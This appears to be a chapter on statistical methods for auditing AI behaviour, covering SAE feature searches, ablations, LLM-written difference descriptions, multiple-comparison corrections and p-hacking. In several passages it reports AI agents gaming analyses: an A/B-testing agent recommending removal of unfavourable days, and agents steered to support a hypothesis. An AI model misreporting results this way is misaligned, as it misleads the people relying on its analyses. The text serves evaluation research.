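Researchers more often apply SAEs to the activations of the model under study. At each layer, OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 small represents each piece of text as 768 numbers, which a public SAE rewrites as 24,576 features. This gives the evaluator a ready-made table with a row for each prompt and a column for each feature. The public website Neuronpedia lists descriptions of the features, which language models wrote after reading text that strongly activated each feature.

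Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, used such a table to ask why GPT-2 small sometimes fails at a simple task. The model has to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". A program generated 300 such prompts from lists of names, places and objects. GPT-2 small got 239 right and 61 wrong.

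For each of the 24,576 features, they compared the average activation on failures and on successes, using the same Welch's t-test as Slice Finder. After the strict Holm correction for the number of tests, 146 features remained significant. The strongest had a very large effect size of 2.93, with an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its Neuronpedia description was about cryptographic keys.

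The prompts had nothing to do with cryptography, but the feature activated almost only on the 45 whose object was "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 42 of these 45 prompts (93%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7%).

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested whether the model fails because the word "keys" activates a feature related to encryption, which interferes with the task. They removed the feature's contribution from the activations, a method called ablation, and ran the model again. If the feature caused the failures, the model should have done better, but the number of correct answers on the 45 prompts fell from three to two. They suggest that the feature may be a side effect, that several features may cause the failures together, or that the cause may lie in an earlier layer.

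In new sets of prompts generated with four other random seeds, the failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%, but a different feature ranked first each time. The split by object is therefore reliable, while the feature chosen to represent it depends largely on which prompts were sampled.

The 146 features represent far fewer than 146 separate findings. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi left out the prompts with "the keys", only five features passed. Although some real differences probably became undetectable with just 19 failures left, most of the original list seems to have been one deviation that showed up in many features. The evaluator could have found it with much less work by splitting the prompts by the eight objects, but only because a program had written the prompts and the list of objects was available.

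This search covered single features. There are about 302 million pairs of features, and two unrelated features that are each active on 10% of prompts would both be active on only about three of the 300 prompts.

SAE features have other limitations. An SAE learns features that help it reconstruct the activations, and a feature for authorship may not be among them. If the model spreads a property over many features, each may be too weak to pass a correction for 24,576 tests. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used one layer and averaged over the last three pieces of text in the prompt, so they could have missed a property that appeared only in other layers or earlier in the prompt. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack.

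### Whether a feature drives the behavior

A single failed ablation could be due to chance. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) reports the same kind of test on hundreds of features, using four SAEs trained on layers of two small Pythia language models.

The study labels each feature with a next word that is unusually common where the feature is active. Suppose that "Paris" is the next word in 0.1% of all positions, but in 1% of the positions where a feature is active. The enrichment is then 10, and the feature gets the label "Paris". The study counts an enrichment above 4 as strong. None of the 16 deliberately meaningless features, such as random directions, reached this threshold.

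The researchers took the 150 most enriched features from each SAE and removed them one at a time, on text that had not been used for labeling. They measured how much this worsened the model's predictions of the feature's word and its predictions elsewhere. A feature passed if the damage to its own word was greater than the damage elsewhere by about two standard errors. The comparison group consisted of features that were active about as often and as strongly but had other labels.

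Of the 600 features, 191 had words too rare in the test text to evaluate, and four had no suitable match. Among the remaining 405, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls. The pass rate ranged from 24% to 58% across the four SAEs.

Enrichment is a good clue, since strongly enriched features were about 90 times as likely to pass as controls. But more than half of the strongly enriched features failed, even though they had the strongest associations the study could find.

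Some features may have failed because the test missed their effects. To check this, the researchers removed directions that should affect the chosen word, since they were computed from the model's sensitivity to changes. The check worked for the two SAEs on the smaller model, where the test detected 90% of these directions and 40% of the enriched features passed. It didn't work for the larger model, so the pass rates there are harder to trust. Adding a feature where it is normally inactive, instead of removing it, gave a pass rate of 65%, and 70% of the features passed at least one of the two tests, so whether a feature "matters" depends partly on the intervention.

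A feature can track a behavior closely without affecting it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose two activations are equal on every prompt and the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first fits perfectly and predicts that raising the first by 1 will raise the output by 1, but changing the first alone leaves the output unchanged. No number of ordinary prompts can reveal this, because the two activations never differ on them.

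Guo and colleagues prove a general limit on what anyone can infer from activations and outputs alone, whatever statistic they use. Ordinary prompts move the activations only in certain directions, and an intervention often moves them in others. Two models could therefore behave identically on all the observed activations and still respond in opposite ways to the intervention.

They then tested predictions on four model–SAE pairs. For ablations that had some effect, a regression on activations predicted the right direction of the change in 17–35% of cases. The gradient, which measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the activations, did so in 91–97%. The regression scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong, and it predicted no change for any feature that was never active at the last position in the prompt, the only position it used.

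Feature rankings can also mislead. The 9-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2 gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that one discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

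### Hypotheses written by a language model

Another approach is to have a language model read two sets of texts and describe how they differ. People can understand the description immediately, but the language model may invent a difference. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that compares a model with an altered version of itself and tries to catch invented differences.

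The pipeline starts by sorting a bank of prompts into contexts, which are groups of prompts on similar subjects. Pope and colleagues used three banks. The first contains statements for 135 personality traits and attitudes, and each trait serves as a context. The second contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and the third contains the openings of Wikipedia sentences. The pipeline embeds the prompts in these two banks and clusters them into 15 and 50 contexts, respectively. Both models answer the same prompts, so differences between their answers can't come from differences in the prompts.

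Within each context, the pipeline sets some prompts aside for testing. It splits by prompt instead of by answer because two answers to the same prompt may be nearly identical, and a description that fits one would then fit the other too.

The pipeline takes 20 pairs of answers from the remaining prompts and shows them to GPT-5, which is instructed to focus on content and meaning more than style and writes a description of at most about 100 words. The three banks together produce 200 descriptions, and therefore 200 hypotheses to test, compared with 24,576 in the audit of GPT-2 small.

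The pipeline then runs a blind test with an LLM judge, a language model that scores or labels the outputs of another. The judge, a cheaper model, receives the description, one of the prompts set aside and one answer to it, with no indication of which model wrote the answer. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer matches the description of the original model. After 80 to 400 judgments per description, the pipeline calculates the AUC, the probability that a random answer from the original model scores higher than a random answer from the altered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

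A description then counts as validated if it passes a rank-based significance test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. For validated descriptions, the pipeline also calculates the AUC on answers from other contexts to see how far the difference extends. Finally, GPT-5 summarizes the recurring themes. The pipeline doesn't test these summaries, so they are weaker evidence than the descriptions.

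Pope and colleagues first tried the pipeline on differences they had created. They instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt a persona and compared it with an unmodified copy. They did this four times for each of 36 personas and looked at the descriptions from the 35 contexts about other personas. In every run, at least one of these descriptions named the right persona, according to another LLM judge that agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. On average, 65% of the contexts led to the right persona.

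This is good evidence that the pipeline can detect a broad change in behavior, but the test was fairly easy. An instruction to adopt a persona affects answers on many subjects, and Pope and colleagues chose personas that show up clearly in free text. Finding a persona in at least one of 35 attempts is also a lenient standard.

### Results on three altered models

They then ran the pipeline on three real alterations. One was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model (this is called reasoning distillation). Another was a Llama model in which they had changed ten facts by directly editing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The third was a Llama model that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter, a procedure known as unlearning. The table gives the average number of validated descriptions over three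 runs, with their average AUC in brackets:

| Alteration | Traits (135 descriptions) | Wikipedia openings (50) | Misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 (0.74) | 25.3 (0.70) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Knowledge editing | 41 (0.63) | 37.3 (0.71) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

The distilled model reasoned step by step, as expected. It also stayed on topic more, identified itself as an AI without personal goals and rejected harmful suggestions more consistently, while the original model sometimes adopted a persona that was open to secrecy or gaining power. Pope and colleagues think the distilled model may have picked up these habits from DeepSeek-R1 along with the reasoning, because DeepSeek-R1 had been trained heavily on human feedback.

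Free text is worth the trouble of analyzing because it can reveal changes that simpler tests miss. A standard test that measures only whether the model leans toward "Yes" or "No" on statements about itself found almost no change in the edited model. In longer answers, however, the model often drifted to politics in Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and it tended to describe entertainers as political figures. One of the ten edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the drift was probably a side effect of the edits. The model also endorsed dominance and justified harm more often, which nobody had intended.

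After unlearning, the pipeline found nothing on the traits, which suggests it doesn't report differences everywhere it looks. On the Wikipedia openings, the altered model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong. These differences were small. An AUC of 0.59 means the judge gave the higher score to the right model in only 59 of 100 pairs. That result was still statistically significant because there were 400 judgments per description. If the judge were guessing, its AUC would typically stray from 0.5 by about 1/√(3 × 400) = 0.029, and 0.59 is about three times as far away.

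The pipeline will miss rare differences and those that the chosen prompts don't bring out. If the altered model does something strange in 1% of its answers, a sample of 20 has only about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of containing even one such answer. GPT-5 would then have to notice that answer and consider it typical. The pipeline also cut answers off at 112 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and used single questions instead of conversations, so it would miss differences that develop slowly.

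For a stratified residual analysis, both sets of texts could come from one model. An evaluator could separate the user messages that the invented assistant answered with criticism from the rest, and ask a language model how the two sets differ. The judge would have to see only the users' messages, because a critical reply would reveal which set a message came from.

### When a readable label is wrong

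All of these methods end with a label in words, usually written by a language model that has read a few examples. The label can include anything the examples have in common, even properties unrelated to the behavior.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an SAE feature that activated on informal French. Its automatic label was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technical troubleshooting, because the examples happened to come from French discussions of technical problems. Another feature had no single good label, since "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" fit it about equally well.

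The system tests each label by writing 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then measures the activations and revises the label where it fails. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the language model, a revised label came out best for 79% of features. However, up to four revised labels were compared with one original, and if all five were equally good, a revised label would come out best 80% of the time. The French example is better evidence for the method.

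A label that has passed a test on fresh data can still be wrong. In the persona experiment, about a third of the validated descriptions did not name the persona, and typically mentioned related but vaguer traits. The judge could still use them to tell the two models apart, with an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the descriptions that got the persona right. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that a validated description may be wrong in some clauses. The descriptions often combine tone, content and opinion, and it may be that only one of these distinguishes the models.

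The same could happen with the assistant that criticizes plans less often when the user wrote them. A language model might report that the assistant is lenient when the user is emotionally invested in the plan. That description would pass a test on new conversations, because people tend to be invested in plans they wrote. A developer who then trained the assistant to be firmer with emotional users could leave most of the problem in place.

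Changing one property at a time, as Sharma and colleagues did with the user's remark, would show which one matters. In the GPT-2 prompts, a program chose the object at random, so the phrase "the keys" itself must be responsible for the failures. The plural alone can't explain them, because "the flowers" was also one of the objects and didn't cause the same failures. For the assistant, the evaluator could write four versions of each request, varying whether the user claims to have written the plan and whether the user sounds invested in it. If only authorship matters, the rate of criticism will fall whenever the user claims to have written the plan, regardless of tone.

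## Why does a search find structure in pure noise?

Suppose an evaluator tests 100 features, none of which affects how the assistant behaves. The search will almost certainly report a few of them anyway. By the definition of the p-value, a feature that makes no difference still has a p-value below 0.05 in 5% of samples. Each test at that threshold therefore has a 5% chance of a false discovery, which means declaring that a feature matters when it does not.

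### How the errors add up

One test avoids a false discovery with probability 0.95. If the evaluator runs m independent tests and no feature matters, the probability that all of them avoid one is 0.95ᵐ. The chance of at least one false discovery, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate, is then

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵐ,

and the expected number of false discoveries is 0.05m.

| Tests | Chance of at least one false discovery | Expected number |
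|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |
| 20,000 | practically 100% | 1,000 |

The last row is the number of slices with one or two conditions that 100 yes/no features allow.

The expected number of false discoveries is correct even when tests are related, but the formula for the chance of at least one holds only for independent tests, and slices overlap. In the extreme case, "the message contains a number" and "the message contains no number" give the same comparison and the same p-value. These two tests have a 5% chance of at least one false discovery instead of 9.75%, but whenever one gives a false discovery, the other does too. Related tests therefore produce false discoveries in clusters.

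Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models that answered the same 400 questions. Comparing every pair takes six tests, for which the formula gives a 26% chance of at least one false positive. In 2,000 simulations, at least one pair differed significantly 19% of the time. This is lower than 26% because many of the comparisons share a model, but it is still almost four times the intended 5%. Among six real models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed at the 0.05 level, and only three still did after correcting for the number of tests.

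### The best of a thousand empty slices

Suppose an assistant's true rate of criticism is 80% in each of 1,000 slices of 200 conversations. The standard error of each measured rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points. Most of the measured rates will be within a few points of 80%, but the largest of 1,000 chance deviations is usually more than three standard errors. The highest rate will be about 89% and the lowest about 70%.

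When there are no real deviations, the smallest of m independent p-values averages 1/(m + 1), so the most extreme of these slices would have a p-value of about 0.001. Someone who saw only that slice would find it convincing.

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, data on the behavior of 100 people and asked whether there were any interesting patterns. The agent compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest result, that people with more education had fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). Eleven variables make 55 pairs, and in pure noise the smallest of 55 independent p-values averages 0.018. If the dataset had eleven variables or more, the agent's best finding was about what one would expect from data with no patterns.

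The largest chance deviation grows slowly with the number of slices. With 200 conversations per slice, it is about 4 points for 10 slices, 7 for 100, 9 for 1,000 and 10 for 10,000. Slice size matters more. With only 50 conversations per slice, the highest of 1,000 slices would be about 16 points above the true value.

The assistant's 30-point shortfall on users' own plans is more than ten standard errors, so no realistic search would produce it by chance. The 10-point deviations in the tone-and-topic example are less secure, because with 250 conversations per cell they are only about four standard errors. A search of 1,000 slices would have about a one in ten chance of producing a deviation that large from noise alone, and a search of 1.3 million would produce more than a hundred on average.

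### Why selected effects shrink

A measured deviation is the true deviation plus noise. Picking the largest measured deviations favors slices where the noise added to the true deviation. On a retest, the noise is new and equally likely to raise or lower the score, so the deviations fall back toward their true values. The slice that scored 89% will score around 80%.

Real effects found by a search also look smaller when retested. Suppose that in many slices of 200 conversations, the assistant truly criticizes 76% of plans, four points below the prediction. To reach p < 0.05, a slice's measured rate must be at least 5.5 points away from 80%. A little under 30% of these slices will pass, and their average measured shortfall will be about 7.5 points, nearly twice the true one. Every slice that passes by falling short overstates the effect, because the threshold is larger than the effect. An evaluator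 who retests one of these slices and measures a four-point shortfall might think the assistant has improved, although nothing has changed.

The exaggeration is worst for small slices and weak effects. A true shortfall of 30 points passes nearly every time, so selection barely distorts its estimate.

### Forking paths

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in a 2013 essay that the multiple-comparisons problem can arise even when an analyst runs only one test. A p-value assumes that the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data had looked like. If the data shaped the choice of test, other data would have led to another test, so chance had several ways to produce a finding. Gelman and Loken called this the garden of forking paths. It can happen even if the analyst acted in good faith and discarded no results.

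For example, suppose an evaluator suspects that the assistant flatters authors and looks through the log before testing. Authors with plans about health seem to get especially gentle replies, so the evaluator tests authorship among health plans and finds p = 0.03. The choice seems reasonable because people are sensitive about their health, but the evaluator would have tested money, careers or travel for an equally plausible reason if the gentle replies had been about that topic. With four topics to choose from, the chance of a false discovery is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%, even though the evaluator ran only one test.

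P-hacking means trying different analyses until one is significant. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes the case of Cornell's Food and Brand Lab, which was famous for findings such as the claim that larger plates make people overeat. Investigators found that the lab had often sliced and reanalyzed its data until something was significant, and eighteen of its papers were retracted.

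### The choices in a study of AI behavior

Studies of AI systems add choices that a survey or a clinical trial does not have. For the invented assistant, they might include these:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Prompt wording | "What do you think of my plan?" or "Please review my plan" |
| Model version | The current release or the previous one |
| Sampling settings | One greedy reply, or the majority of ten random ones |
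| Judge | One of two language models to decide whether a reply is critical |
| Outcome | Any criticism, or only criticism of the main flaw |
| Refusals | Excluded, counted as uncritical, or counted as critical |

That makes 2⁵ × 3 = 96 ways to test the same feature. The results will be similar, so a false positive is less likely than with 96 independent tests, but there are still many chances for one.

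The choice of how to count refusals can decide the result. Suppose that among 200 users' own plans, the assistant criticizes 140, praises 40 and refuses to discuss 20. If refusals count as uncritical, the rate is 70%, which is 10 points below the predicted 80%, with a p-value of about 0.0004. If the evaluator excludes them, the rate is 140 out of 180, or 78%, and the p-value is about 0.46. If they count as critical, the rate is exactly 80%. All three rules are defensible, but an evaluator who picks one after seeing the rates has p-hacked, perhaps without noticing.

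The judge can matter as much as the assistant. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three LLM judges rate the same 141 answers from a safety benchmark and estimated how much each design choice contributed to the uncertainty of the overall score. Differences related to the judges accounted for 73% of the variance, while the wording of the judging prompt alone accounted for less than 0.5%. In this analysis and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small because they ignored such choices. Adding more conversations reduces sampling noise but not the judge's bias.

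A judge that is equally lenient everywhere shifts every slice by the same amount, so it affects the comparison with the prediction but not the comparison between slices. A judge that is lenient about only some conversations is a bigger danger for a search, because its errors look like differences in the assistant's behavior.

### LLM hacking

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this kind of error changes a conclusion. They had 18 language models label texts for 37 annotation tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a tweet takes a side or whether a party manifesto is economically right-wing. They used at least five prompts per task and collected 13 million labels.

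They then tested 2,361 hypotheses. For each one, they split the texts into two groups by a keyword or a recorded property, such as the author's sex, and tested whether the share of a label differed between the groups. A search for slices uses the same test. They ran each test once with human labels and once with each set of model labels, and counted a conclusion from model labels as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels at the 0.05 level.

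| Source of labels | False positives | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The false positives are a share of the hypotheses for which human labels showed no significant difference. The next two columns are shares of the hypotheses for which human labels did show one. The overall error is half the sum of the three columns.

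The larger models missed far fewer real differences than the smallest one but produced just as many false positives. Random labels produced few false positives, because random mistakes fall equally on both halves of the texts and only blur the difference between them. So the models' mistakes must often have been correlated with the feature that split the texts. For example, if the assistant writes more formally to lawyers than to teenagers, a judge that mistakes a formal tone for criticism would find that the assistant criticizes lawyers more often, and adding more conversations would make this false result look more certain.

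People can also exploit these errors deliberately. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt found a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. Those models gave at least 35 combinations per hypothesis, and if each had an independent 26% chance of a false positive, nearly every hypothesis would have had one. The combinations evidently tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between several judges is weaker evidence than it seems.

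The error rates somewhat overstate how often model labels lead to false conclusions. "No difference" means that the human labels gave a p-value above 0.05, so a hypothesis at 0.06 with human labels and 0.04 with model labels counts as an error although almost nothing has changed. The false positive rate was highest, close to 70%, when the human p-value was near 0.05. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also found high error rates far from the threshold. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably label more accurately. However, some tasks had high error rates even where the models agreed closely with the human labels.

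Human labels protected best against false positives. Using 100 human labels and no model labels gave false positives in about 10% of cases, but it missed many real differences.

### AI agents that analyze data

An AI agent can now try a hundred analyses in the time a person needs for one. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same data and question but opposite beliefs. When the question was whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, for example, some agents' instructions included a short paragraph expressing a pro-immigration view, and others' included an anti-immigration one. All were told to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

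The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round, then moved further apart in each round as the groups decided what to try next. Choosing a final model widened the gap again. The agents reproduced 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analyzed the same data. A separate AI reviewer found no major methodological errors in 86% of the reports. Human experts reviewed 40 of the reports, and 31 received a pass from a majority of their reviewers. One analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

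Miao and colleagues also collected the 4,392 analyses of this question that passed review, including those the agents had tried but not reported. The middle 95% of results ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. This range was 2.8 times as wide as the usual confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis affected the result more than the sampling of people did.

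Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, studied the same question and found that belief had less influence. They ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each. An anti-immigration view in the prompt changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. An explicit instruction to look for results that support the hypothesis did change the conclusions. Claude Code then declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs instead of 10%, though its estimates stayed almost the same. This happened mostly because it left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict.

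Belief mattered more in the first study, possibly because the two studies used different models and only the first made each agent choose one result out of 100. Either way, an evaluator who uses an agent to search for slices should log everything the agent tries and read the estimates as well as the summary.

Users also push agents toward false discoveries. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helped staff run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen users. In some sessions, the agent recommended removing days with unfavorable results. Some users asked it whether any seven-day period was significant. If there is no effect, a four-week test has a 19% chance that at least one of its four separate weeks will be significant at the 5% level, and checking overlapping periods as well raises that chance.

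### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and the analysis tests whether the signal in each one changes with the photographs. Several voxels in the salmon's brain showed a statistically significant change. The researchers had deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons, which many published studies also omitted at the time. In an image of 10,000 voxels, even a significance threshold of 0.001 gives ten false discoveries on average.

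*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks. The researchers took BERT, a language model, and replaced its learned weights with random numbers. They then fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and checked whether its activations correlated with the sentiment of the reviews. Several components at several layers correlated significantly, at an uncorrected threshold of 0.05. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance. The paper cites similar findings for other methods, including SAEs, which yield features that seem interpretable even in random networks.

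The correlations are ordinary false discoveries, and a multiple-comparisons correction should remove them. The probe succeeds because a random network scrambles its input but does not erase it. A review with the word "awful" still produces different activations from one with "wonderful", and the probe can learn the difference. A correction can't remove this result because the relationship is real, but it doesn't show that the network has learned about sentiment.

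The paper's remedy is to run the same method on random versions of the network. With B random versions, the p-value is (1 + the number that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1), so the lowest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 versions and 0.0099 with 100. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions. BERT may still represent sentiment, but this kind of probe can't separate what the network learned from what was already in the words.

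### Searching data that contain nothing

An evaluator can do the same with a search for slices, most simply by shuffling the outcomes. The evaluator keeps every conversation's features but randomly reassigns the 800 criticisms and 200 uncritical replies among the 1,000 conversations. This removes any relationship between the features and the behavior but preserves the slices' sizes and overlaps. The evaluator runs the entire search on the shuffled log, records the best slice's score, and repeats this 99 times.

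If three of the 99 shuffled logs produce a top score at least as high as the real one, the p-value for the real finding is (1 + 3) / 100 = 0.04. This is the chance that a search over this many overlapping slices would produce a score this high if there were no real deviation to find. The evaluator doesn't need to know how many independent tests the search involves.

The result is valid only if the rerun includes every step that depended on the data. If the evaluator would have changed the rule for refusals or moved a cutoff after seeing the results, they must make the same kind of adjustment on the shuffled logs. People find this hard to do honestly 99 times, but an agent can. Miao and colleagues gave their agents data in which they had randomly broken any link between immigration and attitudes to welfare. Agents with opposing beliefs still reached opposing conclusions, and the gap between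 their conclusions was 40% as large as on the real data.

The same check works when a language model proposes the features. The evaluator can randomly split the user messages into two groups, ask the model how the groups differ, and count how many of its descriptions pass the later tests. If the random groups yield about as many validated descriptions as the real groups, the descriptions from the real groups are weak evidence of a real difference.

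Shuffling conversations individually can also make chance patterns look rarer than they are. If one user had 30 similar conversations, this method treats them as unrelated, so for features of users the evaluator should shuffle whole users. *When AI Does Science* (2025) reports a similar difficulty. It compared three findings of KOSMOS, an autonomous AI scientist, with results from random sets of genes, and judged one finding well supported, one plausible and one false. The comparison treated genes as interchangeable, although genes in the same pathway are related.

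Shuffling also can't detect a biased judge. If the judge is lenient whenever the user sounds upset, the real log shows a false slice, but the shuffled logs don't, because shuffling breaks the link between leniency and tone. To catch this bias, the evaluator needs cases where the right answer is known. For example, the evaluator can attach the same reply to an upset message and a calm one, and check whether the judge's verdict changes.

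Thomas and colleagues built two such tests. In one, models looked for AI-written text among scientific peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the true share should be zero. In the other, models saw what a person had eaten on two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day should be lower about half the time. They counted an analysis as hacked if it labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or if it picked the second day at least 53% of the time. The second threshold is too loose for their sample of 100 pairs, since a model that guessed at random would reach it in about 31% of trials.

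## Which corrections control false discoveries, and what do they cost?

An evaluator can shuffle the log to test whether the best slice in a search beats chance. But a search usually returns a list of slices, and the evaluator has to decide how many to believe. A correction for multiple comparisons is a rule for deciding this that sets stricter thresholds when there are more tests and comes with a guarantee about false discoveries.

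Suppose a search tests ten slices and gets the p-values 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.026, 0.029, 0.20, 0.41, 0.63 and 0.88. Six are below 0.05. If no slice had a real deviation, the expected number below 0.05 would be 0.5, so some of the six deviations are probably real, but the evaluator doesn't know which.

Some corrections limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false discovery. Others limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of declared discoveries that are false. Here m is the number of tests, α is the chosen limit (0.05), and a true null is a slice whose feature makes no difference. The evaluator doesn't know m₀, the number of true nulls.

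### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction keeps a slice only if its p-value is at most α/m, which is 0.005 for ten slices at α = 0.05. A slice with no real deviation has at most a 0.005 chance of passing. The chance that at least one of ten such slices passes is at most the sum of their separate chances, 10 × 0.005 = 0.05. This limit holds however the tests are related, even if the slices overlap.

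Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and counts the earlier ones as discoveries.

Holm's method also works because at most m − m₀ slices come before the first true null in the sorted list, so the threshold for that null is at most α/m₀. The method can make a false discovery only if it keeps this slice, which requires one of the m₀ true nulls to have a p-value of at most α/m₀. By the same addition as before, the chance of that is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α.

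Holm's method keeps every slice that Bonferroni's keeps and sometimes more, and it requires no extra assumptions. But the gain is small when most slices fail. In the audit of GPT-2 small, the threshold for the last of the 146 features that passed was only 0.6% more lenient than Bonferroni's.

### Benjamini–Hochberg

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is by far the most popular way to control the FDR, according to the overview *Multiple testing* (2026). It sorts the p-values and finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is at most iα/m. It then keeps that slice and every slice with a smaller p-value, including any that missed their own thresholds.

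The table gives the thresholds for the first seven slices, with the kept slices' thresholds in bold. The last column gives thresholds from a stricter variant for tests that may depend on one another in any way.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | **0.005** | **0.0050** | **0.005** | **0.0017** |
| 2 | 0.004 | **0.005** | **0.0056** | **0.010** | 0.0034 |
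| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | **0.015** | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | **0.020** | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | **0.025** | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.029 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | **0.030** | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0120 |
| Slices kept | | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

The fifth slice misses its threshold, but the method keeps it because the sixth passes. With ten true nulls, an average of 0.26 p-values would fall at or below a cutoff of 0.026, which is 5.2% of the five slices found. At a cutoff of 0.029, the average would be 0.29, or 4.8% of six slices, so the longer list has a lower estimated share of false discoveries.

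*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) collects short proofs of the guarantee. In one of them, for independent tests, R is the number of slices kept. Each true null among them adds 1/R to the share of false discoveries, so the expected share is the average contribution of a single true null multiplied by m₀, the number of true nulls.

Take one true null with p-value p. Set p to zero, rerun the method, and call the new number of kept slices R′. If the method had kept the slice anyway, then R′ = R, because lowering a p-value that already passes changes nothing. (Changing 0.026 to zero in the example still leaves six slices.) So the method keeps the slice exactly when p ≤ R′α/m. Since R′ doesn't depend on p, the chance of this is R′α/m, whatever R′ happens to be. When it does happen, the slice contributes 1/R′. The average contribution is therefore

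(R′α/m) × (1/R′) = α/m,

and the m₀ true nulls together contribute m₀α/m, which is at most α. If six of the ten slices are true nulls, the FDR is 3%.

If all the slices are true nulls, the share of false discoveries is 100% whenever the method reports anything, so the FDR equals the chance of reporting anything. A search that uses this method on pure noise therefore reports nothing at least 95% of the time.

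### When the tests are related

Slices share conversations, so their tests are rarely independent. Wang shows that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee also holds under a kind of positive dependence, meaning roughly that a low p-value for one true null never makes the other p-values tend higher. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) notes that under this condition another procedure always does at least as well as Benjamini–Hochberg.

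Overlapping slices often meet the condition if the evaluator only looks for rates below the prediction, because a few odd conversations lower the rates of all the slices they belong to. But comparing each slice with all the other cases can violate the condition, because if casual messages get less criticism by chance, formal messages get more by comparison. Testing for deviations in both directions, as most searches do, isn't covered either.

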